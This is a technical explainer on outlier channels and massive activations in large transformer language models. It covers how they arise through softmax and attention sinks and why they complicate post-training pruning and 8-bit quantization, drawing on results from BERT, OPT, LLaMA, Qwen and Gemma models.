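# Outlier features in large transformers and their effect on pruning

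## Background: transformer channels, linear layers and pruning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's stored data is mostly weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and most weights are in large matrices. Pruning shrinks a trained model by setting some of its weights to zero or by removing whole parts of it, which saves memory and, on suitable hardware, time. Outlier features, a few internal channels whose values are far larger than the rest, make it harder to choose which weights to remove.

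### Tokens, channels and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token in a table of embeddings. In the 2017 transformer $d$ was 512, and in today's large models it is usually several thousand. A channel is one fixed position in the vector, which many papers call a "feature" or "feature dimension". Channel 1,000 is the same coordinate for every token and at every depth of the network. An activation is the value at one channel for one token at one depth.

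The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block (also "MLP") works on each token separately. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, give the arrangement for a current model in two lines:

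$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x))$$
$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

The bare $x$ and $h$ after the equals signs are the residual connections. Because of them, each part adds to the vector rather than replacing it. Jurafsky and Martin describe the running sum as a residual stream, from which every component takes its input and to which it adds its output. This matters for outliers because whatever an early layer adds to channel 1,000 is still there thirty layers later, unless some layer in between adds an opposite amount.

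RMSNorm, the normalisation step, divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each channel by a learned gain $\gamma$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as $\text{RMSNorm}(x) = x/\text{RMS}(x)\cdot\gamma$. Normalisation is meant to keep the input of each part in a predictable range, since activations otherwise tend to grow or shrink exponentially with depth. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the residual addition. Current models normalise before attention and before the feedforward block, which changes only the copy that enters each part and leaves the large values in the stream.

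Normalisation also leaves the ratios between channels unchanged before the gain, because it divides every channel by the same number. For example, a vector with 4,096 channels, all of size 1 except for one of size 1,000, has a root mean square of about 15.7. Dividing by this makes the large channel about 64 and each of the others about 0.06, so the ratio between them is still a thousand to one.

Attention uses four matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token's normalised vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, then divides by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The model uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream. Several "heads"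 do this in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices.

The feedforward block in most current models has three matrices:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x)\big)$$

Here SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up projections produce an intermediate vector longer than $d$, typically by a factor of three or four. The down projection, $W_{\text{down}}$, maps this vector back to $d$ channels, and the result goes into the stream. Because the block multiplies two quantities that both grow with its input, an intermediate value can grow with roughly the square of that input. Some older models have two matrices instead of three, and the second serves as the down projection. These include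 Meta's OPT family, which was used in much of the early pruning work.

A typical transformer layer has seven large matrices, which contain nearly all the prunable parameters. The smallest model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has 24 layers of width 1,024. Counting the matrix entries shows that about 327 million of its 360 million parameters are in these matrices. Almost all the rest are in the embedding table, which pruning methods normally don't prune.

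### Linear layers

Each of the seven matrices acts as a linear layer:

$$y = Wx, \qquad y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

The vector $x$ holds the input channels, $y$ holds the output channels, and $W$ has one row for each output and one column for each input. Some models also add a constant vector, called a bias, but many recent ones don't. Column $j$ contains all the weights that multiply $x_j$, and row $i$ contains all the weights used to compute $y_i$. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero removes the term $W_{ij}x_j$ from $y_i$ and leaves every other output unchanged.

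Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, group weight matrices by whether they read the residual stream ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$) or write to it ($W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$). An unusually large channel in the stream therefore corresponds to one column in each of the five matrices that read it and one row in each of the two that write to it. The columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ correspond to the coordinates of the intermediate vector, which have their own large and small values and are in arbitrary order. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, use the fact that these coordinates can be reordered freely, provided the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are reordered together with the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$.

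The input vectors of all the tokens in a text form the columns of a matrix $X$. The layer's outputs are $Y = WX$, and row $j$ of $X$ contains the activations of channel $j$ across all the tokens. This notation varies between papers. Jurafsky and Martin write $xW$, which swaps the roles of rows and columns, and others keep $W$ as it is here but give $X$ one row per token.

### Pruning a trained model

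A network can be pruned before, during or after training. Large language models are usually pruned afterwards, which *PermLLM* (2025) attributes to cost. Older methods prune a network and then train it again to repair the damage. In *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) repeated the entire original training run after pruning, which few people can afford for a model with billions of weights. Post-training pruning uses a finished model and a small amount of text, with no further training. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned models of 175 billion parameters this way in about four hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). Pruning is attractive at that size because the weights of a 175-billion-parameter GPT model fill at least 320 gigabytes, and running it takes five GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

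This small amount of text is called the calibration data. Running it through the model gives the matrix $X$ for every linear layer, which can be used to estimate how removing a weight affects the outputs. Many methods choose which weights to set to zero by minimizing the reconstruction error, which is the size of the change in $WX$ on this text. Frantar and Alistarh drew 128 segments of 2,048 tokens at random from C4, a collection of web text. That is about 262,000 tokens, far fewer than a model sees in training. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, still use 128 sequences of that length, and they name C4 and Wikipedia as the common defaults. They also show that the choice of text can determine which abilities survive pruning.

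Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. Unstructured pruning can zero any weight, so it does the least harm at a given sparsity. However, GPUs multiply matrices in regular blocks, and Mishra and colleagues report that scattered zeros give negligible speedups, and sometimes slowdowns, at sparsities as high as 95%. Structured pruning removes entire rows, columns or layers. This leaves smaller ordinary matrices, which run fast, but the model loses accuracy at lower sparsity than with unstructured pruning.

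The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA built into the company's hardware. It divides each row of $W$ into consecutive groups of four weights and requires at least two weights in each group to be zero. The hardware stores the two remaining weights and a two-bit position for each, so four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36, and it skips the multiplications by zero. In theory this doubles the speed, but the actual gain depends on how many tokens the GPU processes at once. Lee and colleagues measured cases on a recent GPU where the sparse multiplication was slower than the ordinary one.

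The 4:8 pattern requires at least four zeros in every group of eight consecutive weights. Like 2:4, it gives 50% sparsity, but it is less restrictive because it allows 70 ways to set exactly four of the eight weights to zero, while 2:4 allows only 36.

*Search Spaces for Neural Model Training* (2021) specifies that the groups must run along the dimension that the multiplication sums over, so each group covers four neighbouring input channels. The order of the channels therefore matters. If three important channels fall in the same group, every output must lose its weight on at least one of them. Reordering the channels before pruning can reduce this loss. When Mishra and colleagues reordered the columns of a random matrix before pruning it, the total magnitude of the surviving weights rose from 83.7 to 102.9.

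### Magnitude pruning and how to measure the damage

The simplest rule for choosing which weights to set to zero is magnitude pruning, which removes those with the smallest absolute value $|W_{ij}|$. One can rank the weights within each layer or across the whole network. For 2:4 sparsity, one removes the two smallest in each group of four. Magnitude pruning does not use $X$, so it needs no calibration data. On smaller image-recognition networks, it can often remove half the weights or more with little loss of accuracy.

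To say how well a pruned language model has survived, researchers mostly report its perplexity on a standard text such as WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For a text of $t$ tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

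By this measure, magnitude pruning fails badly on large language models. When Frantar and Alistarh used it to remove half the weights of OPT-175B, perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000, close to what uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give. Their own method also removed half the weights but reached 8.21, slightly better than the original, so the number of missing weights alone can't explain the failure.

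The other usual measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right with no worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. It is easier to interpret than perplexity but noisier. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, OPT-175B scored 75.6% intact and 80.9% after Frantar and Alistarh's method pruned it to 2:4 sparsity, but this gain is not good evidence that pruning improved the model. Averages over several tasks are steadier. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used seven tasks, on which the intact LLaMA-7B averages 60.0%. Magnitude pruning lowered that average to 46.9% with unstructured zeros, 46.0% with 4:8 sparsity and 44.7% with 2:4.

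Similar average scores on common-sense tests can hide large differences on other tasks. Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with four different choices of calibration text. The four models' average scores on two common-sense tests were within 2.85 points of one another. On programming tests, however, the model calibrated on C4 kept 0.4% of its original score, while the one calibrated on a balanced mixture kept 52.3%. Harder tests also detect damage that older ones do not. When Lee and colleagues used Frantar and Alistarh's method to prune the feedforward blocks of Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, in the 2:4 pattern, its score on a set of programming problems fell from 60.2 to 43.1. The 2023 papers that report "minor loss" generally measured it on WikiText and short multiple-choice questions.

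Sun and colleagues attribute the problem with magnitude pruning to its ignoring the input. They illustrate this with a two-input neuron, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose $w_1 = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 1.0$. Magnitude pruning removes $w_1$, the smaller weight, which is sensible if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are of similar size. But if $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 1$, the full output is 91, and removing $w_1$ reduces it to 1, while removing $w_2$ reduces it only to 90.

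That arithmetic is enough to decide which weights can be removed for one neuron and one token. A real layer is harder to prune because it has thousands of inputs, their sizes change from token to token, some of them rise and fall together, and the residual stream carries any error in the output to every later layer. A pruning method has to choose which weights to remove when the weights differ little in size but their inputs differ greatly.

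## What outlier channels and massive activations are

Researchers first saw how heavily a transformer can depend on a few channels in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by guessing hidden words. Each of its layers ends with LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm. For a token's vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, LayerNorm computes

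$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j$$

where the scale $\gamma_j$ and the bias $\beta_j$ are learned numbers for channel $j$. Setting both to zero makes channel $j$ zero for every token at the end of that layer.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) searched for channels whose scale and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 channels, 308 and 381, met this criterion. The researchers set the scales and biases of both channels to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, or about 0.00004%.

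The model's loss on hidden words in WikiText rose from 2.30 to 4.53, which raised its perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Zeroing two random channels instead gave a loss of 2.31, averaged over 1,000 draws. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT that also has two such channels, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. In copies of BERT trained further on particular tasks, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.1 to 56.2, and the score for rating how similar two sentences are fell from 88.8 to 44.7.

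The damage was much smaller when the team disabled the channels before this further training, with no task losing more than 2.9 points. So BERT can learn to do without the two channels, but only if it is trained further after losing them. That is a problem for post-training pruning, which gives the model no chance to adapt. However, Kovaleva and colleagues saw no significant change when they zeroed the matching rows of BERT's weight matrices. The sensitive parameters were in LayerNorm, which pruning normally leaves alone, so the damage from disabling the channels doesn't by itself imply that pruning the matrices would break BERT.

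Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment over five training runs. Removing the two channels lowered accuracy on the sentence-inference task from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random channels left it at 84.5%. They also found that the size of a token's value in both channels correlated with how often the token occurs in the training data, far more than in random channels. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for channel 381 and in the early layers for channel 308.

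Disabling the two channels also removed a common attention pattern, in which many tokens attend to punctuation and to the special markers that open and close the input. Punctuation and these markers are very frequent, so the effects of frequency and attention are hard to separate. Puccetti and colleagues found a weaker version of the outlier effect in an image model, but no outliers in models of protein sequences or speech. They suggest this is because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

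### Outlier channels in large language models

Much larger models have such channels too. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) set out to halve the memory that language models need by rounding their weights and activations to 8-bit integers. Simple rounding worked reasonably well for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, but less well for larger ones. The usual method scales a vector so that its largest entry becomes 127, then rounds every entry to an integer. If the largest entry is 3.5, the representable values are about 0.03 apart. If it is 60, they are about 0.47 apart, and every entry smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero. One very large channel can therefore erase much of the information in the others.

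Dettmers and colleagues examined the inputs to the attention projections and the first feedforward matrix. They counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose a magnitude of 6 because handling every channel with values that large separately eliminated the harm from rounding. They set the two percentages so that only one channel would qualify in their smallest model.

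They applied this definition to ten models: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from EleutherAI, a research group. The table orders them by perplexity on C4, and its last column gives the median size of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median size |
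|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
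| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

The change looks abrupt as model size increases. Dettmers and colleagues report that the share of affected layers rises from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, although their detailed figures show 62% for the smaller model. But the smaller model is GPT-J and the larger one is from Fairseq, so they differ in design, software and training as well as size. The Fairseq series has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the rise within that series could have happened anywhere in that gap.

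Perplexity orders the models more sensibly than size does, because it also reflects how much text a model was trained on and how good that text was. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 has fewer outlier channels than the slightly smaller Fairseq model, which is odd given its size but makes sense given that it predicts text much worse. The choice of axis also affects how steep the rise looks. In the range from the 1.3-billion to the 13-billion Fairseq model, the step from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters covers about 5% of the range on a logarithmic scale of size but about 15% in perplexity, so the same rise looks only a third as steep when plotted against perplexity.

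Dettmers and colleagues conclude that outliers grow smoothly, following an exponential curve as perplexity falls. The number of outlier channels fits this, since it never drops as perplexity falls. The share of affected layers fits less well. It goes from 64% to 52% to 62% and then straight to 100%, and a smooth curve through ten points can hide a jump like that.

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contains about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels. Most outlier channels keep the same sign throughout. Values in ordinary channels usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5.

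To measure how much the models depend on these channels, the team set them to zero, at most seven per model, and passed the altered vectors through the rest of the network. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they zeroed seven random channels. In a separate test, they zeroed the outliers at the input to each attention block, one layer at a time so that errors could not build up. The average attention weight on the top-ranked token fell from about 40% to about 20%.

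In the 13-billion-parameter model, symmetric 8-bit rounding with a separate scale for each vector raised perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48. Keeping the outlier channels, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and rounding everything else brought perplexity back to 12.45, so those channels had caused the whole increase.

Later work found that not all large models have outliers or depend on them. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters that lose almost no performance under simple 8-bit rounding. They attribute outlier channels to training choices rather than to size.

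In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a channel as an outlier if its median value was among the top 1% of values in that layer, which gave 4 to 36 channels per model. Most of these channels are not outliers in earlier layers, so the set largely differs from the one Dettmers and colleagues studied. Zeroing the last-layer outliers cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, but only from 42.7% to 42.5% in OPT-13B and from 48.4% to 48.0% in Gemma-9B.

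In most of the models, these last-layer channels push predictions towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier channels of Pythia-12B and zeroed the other 5,084, its most frequent predictions were "the" and "a". Removing the outliers made the models predict common words less often. Puccetti and colleagues, however, had found that BERT predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues think the difference may come from the type of model or from how each team picked its channels.

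### Massive activations

An outlier channel has large activations for many tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described massive activations, which are rarer and much more extreme. They counted a single activation in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that depth.

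LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations for a given text. In one example, their magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. They are always in channels 1415 and 2533, and they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has only two, in channels 2100 and 4743 of the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest reaches about 7,000, and some occur at words such as "and" and "of".

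In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear all at once in the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced this rise and fall in seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, where a block is either the attention or the feedforward part of a layer, add the huge values to the residual stream. The blocks in between typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the residual connections carry the huge values along nearly unchanged. One or more late blocks then cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

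Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model needs these values by changing them at the layer where they first appear and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Model | Change to the massive activations | WikiText perplexity | Mean zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
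| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing on these five tasks would score about 40%, so the models with zeroed values had lost all the measured ability. Zeroing the same number of activations of median size did no harm.

The team took the means from 100 other texts, so the means contain nothing about the text the model is reading. They work just as well, which implies that the massive activations carry no information about the text and act like the constant bias in a linear layer. The values of the massive activations also vary little. In LLaMA2-7B the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in LLaMA2-13B it averages −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15.

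Normalisation makes the input to the next layer even more constant. The first and second of the four LLaMA2-7B values have a ratio of 1.69, and the third and fourth have a ratio of 1.68, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. If so, dividing each token's 4,096-channel vector by its root mean square turns both pairs into about 55 and 33, even though the second pair starts at about a third the size of the first. An ordinary entry of 0.2 in the first token's vector shrinks to about 0.004. The next layer therefore receives almost the same vector for both tokens, whatever they are, with two large entries and very little else. Setting the massive values to zero replaces this vector with an ordinary-looking one.

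Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in the layers after massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them, whatever those tokens mean. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

### How the two kinds of outlier differ

In the matrix $X$ from the calibration data, an outlier channel is a row that is large overall, while a massive activation in the stream affects only one or two entries of a row. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether the two occur in the same channels. They counted a channel as an outlier if it met the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues on more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained the massive activations.

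The definitions partly explain this separation. Two tokens in a 4,096-token text make up 0.05% of the positions, far below the 6% required for an outlier channel. A channel with massive activations could qualify only if its values were also fairly large for many ordinary tokens. A typical outlier channel in the Dettmers data, meanwhile, has values of 40 or 60, which are too small to count as massive. So the result does not rule out a common origin, but it means a method for finding one kind can miss the other completely.

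The two kinds also get very different scores from a pruning method that measures how large each input channel is on the calibration text. Suppose a matrix takes its input from the residual stream, the segment has 2,048 tokens, and ordinary entries are about 1 after normalisation. The squared entries of an ordinary channel then add up to about 2,000. An outlier channel with a value of 40 at three quarters of the positions gives about 2.5 million, 1,200 times as much. A channel that holds a normalised massive activation of 55 at two tokens gives only about 8,000, four times the ordinary amount. These figures are rough and ignore the learned gains, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The sum is a poor indicator of which channel is more important to the model.

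The 2021 work on BERT relates to both outlier channels and massive activations. The two BERT channels have unusually large values for up to 95% of tokens, like the outlier channels of Dettmers and colleagues. Sun, Chen and colleagues note that other researchers found a single large normalisation weight in LLaMA2-13B whose removal ruins the model, and that this weight belongs to channel 2100, one of the two with massive activations.

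### Disagreements over newer models

The 2024 zeroing experiment covered only two language models, both from the LLaMA2 family. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated it on many more in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, using the same definition of massive activations. They also placed the usual beginning-of-text marker before each text, which the 2024 experiments omitted by default. The table gives WikiText perplexity for twelve of the models.

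| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

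Massive activations are indispensable, as the 2024 paper describes them, in the models at the top of this table but not in those at the bottom. The paper's other finding, that setting the values to their mean is harmless, held for almost every model. Owen and colleagues could not reliably predict which models would break. Models in which the values rise abruptly, stay level and fall abruptly tended to be the fragile ones, but Gemma-7B is an exception.

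If the larger OPT models behave like OPT-6.7B, then a loss of massive activations can't explain why magnitude pruning ruins them, and the early pruning results on OPT may be a poor guide to LLaMA or Mistral.

Owen and colleagues also found exceptions to the earlier account of where massive activations occur. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, some occur on content words such as "polished" and "cold". Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models have none unless the text starts with the beginning-of-text marker, so the extremes in the calibration data used to prune these models depend on whether the marker is included. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations.

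The introduction to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) nevertheless states that every model examined so far has activations hundreds or thousands of times the typical value. Whether that is true depends on the threshold used. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recent open models on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 of them met the 2024 criterion.

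Of the four models that failed, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak of 7,968, but the median value in the same token's vector is 13.9, so the peak is only about 570 times the median. The other three belong to the Qwen3.5 family, whose activations are small overall. In the smallest of these models, with 0.8 billion parameters, the largest value is 122, about 55 times its vector's median. Chen and colleagues compare a value with the rest of one token's vector, whereas the 2024 paper uses the median over all tokens, so a borderline model could pass one version of the test and fail the other.

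In these measurements, larger models had larger peaks within most families, but model family mattered more than size. The Qwen3.5 peaks are in the hundreds or low thousands, while Gemma3-27B reaches 696,320. In two matched pairs, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of about the same total size. Two pairs are few, and the models in each may also have been trained differently. In Qwen2.5 the peak stays level across the middle layers, but in Qwen3.5 and Gemma it grows gradually with depth.

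Many recent models, including Qwen3.5, use full attention in only some of their layers and linear attention or a similar method in the rest. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined 12 public models of this kind, with up to 397 billion parameters. In these models, the extreme values peak just before each full-attention layer. The values then fade if full-attention layers are rare, but if those layers are common, the peaks join into the familiar plateau.

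Su and colleagues report this pattern in Qwen3.5 models too, the family in which Chen and colleagues found three of their four failures. The two findings are compatible because Su and colleagues tracked the largest value of the token that draws the most attention, without requiring that value to pass a fixed threshold.

They also removed the peaks from six small hybrids, with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, by setting the four largest values of the first token to zero at the input to each full-attention layer. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, with relative losses of 22% to 64% depending on the model. Perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1, which is serious but much less severe than the collapse of LLaMA2. The damage also varied by task. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 66.8% on a test of physical common sense, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest of three tests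 of finding a fact in a long text.

Chen and colleagues measured how large activations get, which does not show how much a model depends on them. The massive activations in Gemma-3 models are so large that Owen and colleagues could not run these models in the usual 16-bit format, yet setting those activations to zero in Gemma-3-12B changed perplexity by 0.03. In LLaMA2-13B the largest value is under 1,300, but the model stops working without its two massive activations.

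## Why outliers appear and whether training can remove them

An explanation of outliers has to fit both the models that collapse without their massive activations and those, such as OPT-6.7B, that work without them. The most common explanation starts with softmax, the step that turns attention scores into attention weights.

### The softmax account

Because softmax weights add up to one, an attention head always adds some weighted average of value vectors to the residual stream, even for a token that gains nothing from its context. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that first tokens, punctuation and other tokens with little meaning need almost no update, so a head's ideal output for them is close to zero. The head can produce this output by giving nearly all its weight to one token with a very small value vector, called the attention sink.

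This requires a large gap between scores. If one key scores $M$ and the other $n-1$ keys score zero, the first key gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^M}{e^M + n - 1}$$

With 2,048 tokens, a score of 4 gives a weight of 2.6%, and a score of 10 gives 91%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the largest score grew from 4 to 10 during training, which is roughly the increase the formula requires.

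Massive activations create the gap between attention scores for sink tokens and those for ordinary tokens. Normalisation turns any token that carries them into almost the same vector, dominated by two entries, so the token's key is close to a fixed combination of two columns of $W_K$, whatever the text. Training can then shape a head's queries to point towards that key. In the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, An and colleagues found that queries and sink keys line up in two coordinates, 58 and 122. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative in such layers, while scores with a sink's key are slightly positive, which is enough to attract most of the attention weight. The sink tokens' value vectors are small, so this attention adds little to the residual stream.

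The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. A network can also easily treat it differently, because it can attend only to itself and each attention layer therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position and found that 31,887 of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested, although the same tokens rarely developed massive activations later in a text. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they undergo nearly the same transformation as a first token.

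*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layers where massive activations and attention sinks first appear. Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This fits the idea that a trained model uses the activations to create the sink.

During training, attention sinks may cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) argues that when many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients all pass through its value vector, and this concentration produces the massive activations. An and colleagues also argue from gradients, and add that normalisation compresses the range of values entering attention, so the feedforward blocks before it must produce far larger values to compensate. Simple arithmetic explains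 why softmax leads to sinks, but the account of how sinks lead to massive activations is tentative and needs experimental support.

### Bias or scaling factor

Sun, Chen and colleagues, who found that fixed averages can replace massive activations without harm, concluded that the activations give attention a constant bias. An and colleagues think this misses the more important effect. Suppose a head gives weight $a$ to the sink $s$. Its output is then

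$$(1-a)\sum_{i\neq s}\tilde p_i\,v_i \;+\; a\,v_s$$

where $\tilde p_i$ are the weights the head would give the other tokens if the sink were absent. The second term resembles a bias, since $v_s$ hardly changes between texts. The first term is everything the head has gathered from the context, multiplied by $1-a$. In LLaMA2-7B the sinks' share of attention ranges from about 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, so this factor ranges from 0.8 down to 0.05. An and colleagues call it a context-aware scaling factor.

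If outliers exist to provide a bias or a scaling factor, a model with that component built in shouldn't develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models to test the bias explanation. One was standard, one had an extra sink token before every text, and one had a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$ in every head. All three reached the same performance, but only the model with the extra keys and values had no massive activations. The sink token may have failed to prevent them because its key still had to come from the ordinary layers.

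The extra key and value add $a\mathbf{v}'$ to the output and, by taking a share $a$ of the attention, multiply the rest of the output by $1-a$. An and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models of about 124 million parameters, each on about 2 billion tokens, to separate these two effects.

| Attention variant | What it adds | Extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | yes |
| Fixed bias | a constant vector | yes |
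| Context-dependent bias | $a\mathbf{v}'$, without shrinking the rest | yes |
| Extra key and value | $a\mathbf{v}'$, and shrinks the rest by $1-a$ | no |
| Explicit scaling | a learned factor, computed from the input, that multiplies the output | no |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because those two variants differ only in the shrinking. The team also trained a GPT-2 model with sigmoid attention, in which each weight lies between zero and one but they need not add up to one, and a 120-million-parameter Llama-style model with explicit scaling. Neither model had outliers. The evidence favours scaling over bias, but it comes from models hundreds of times smaller than those people usually want to prune.

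Larger models give a similar result. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of each head by a gate, a number between zero and one that the model computes from the current token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that, in a model with 15 billion total parameters, gating cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the mean largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A single gate value shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. This makes sense if each head has to be turned down by a different amount.

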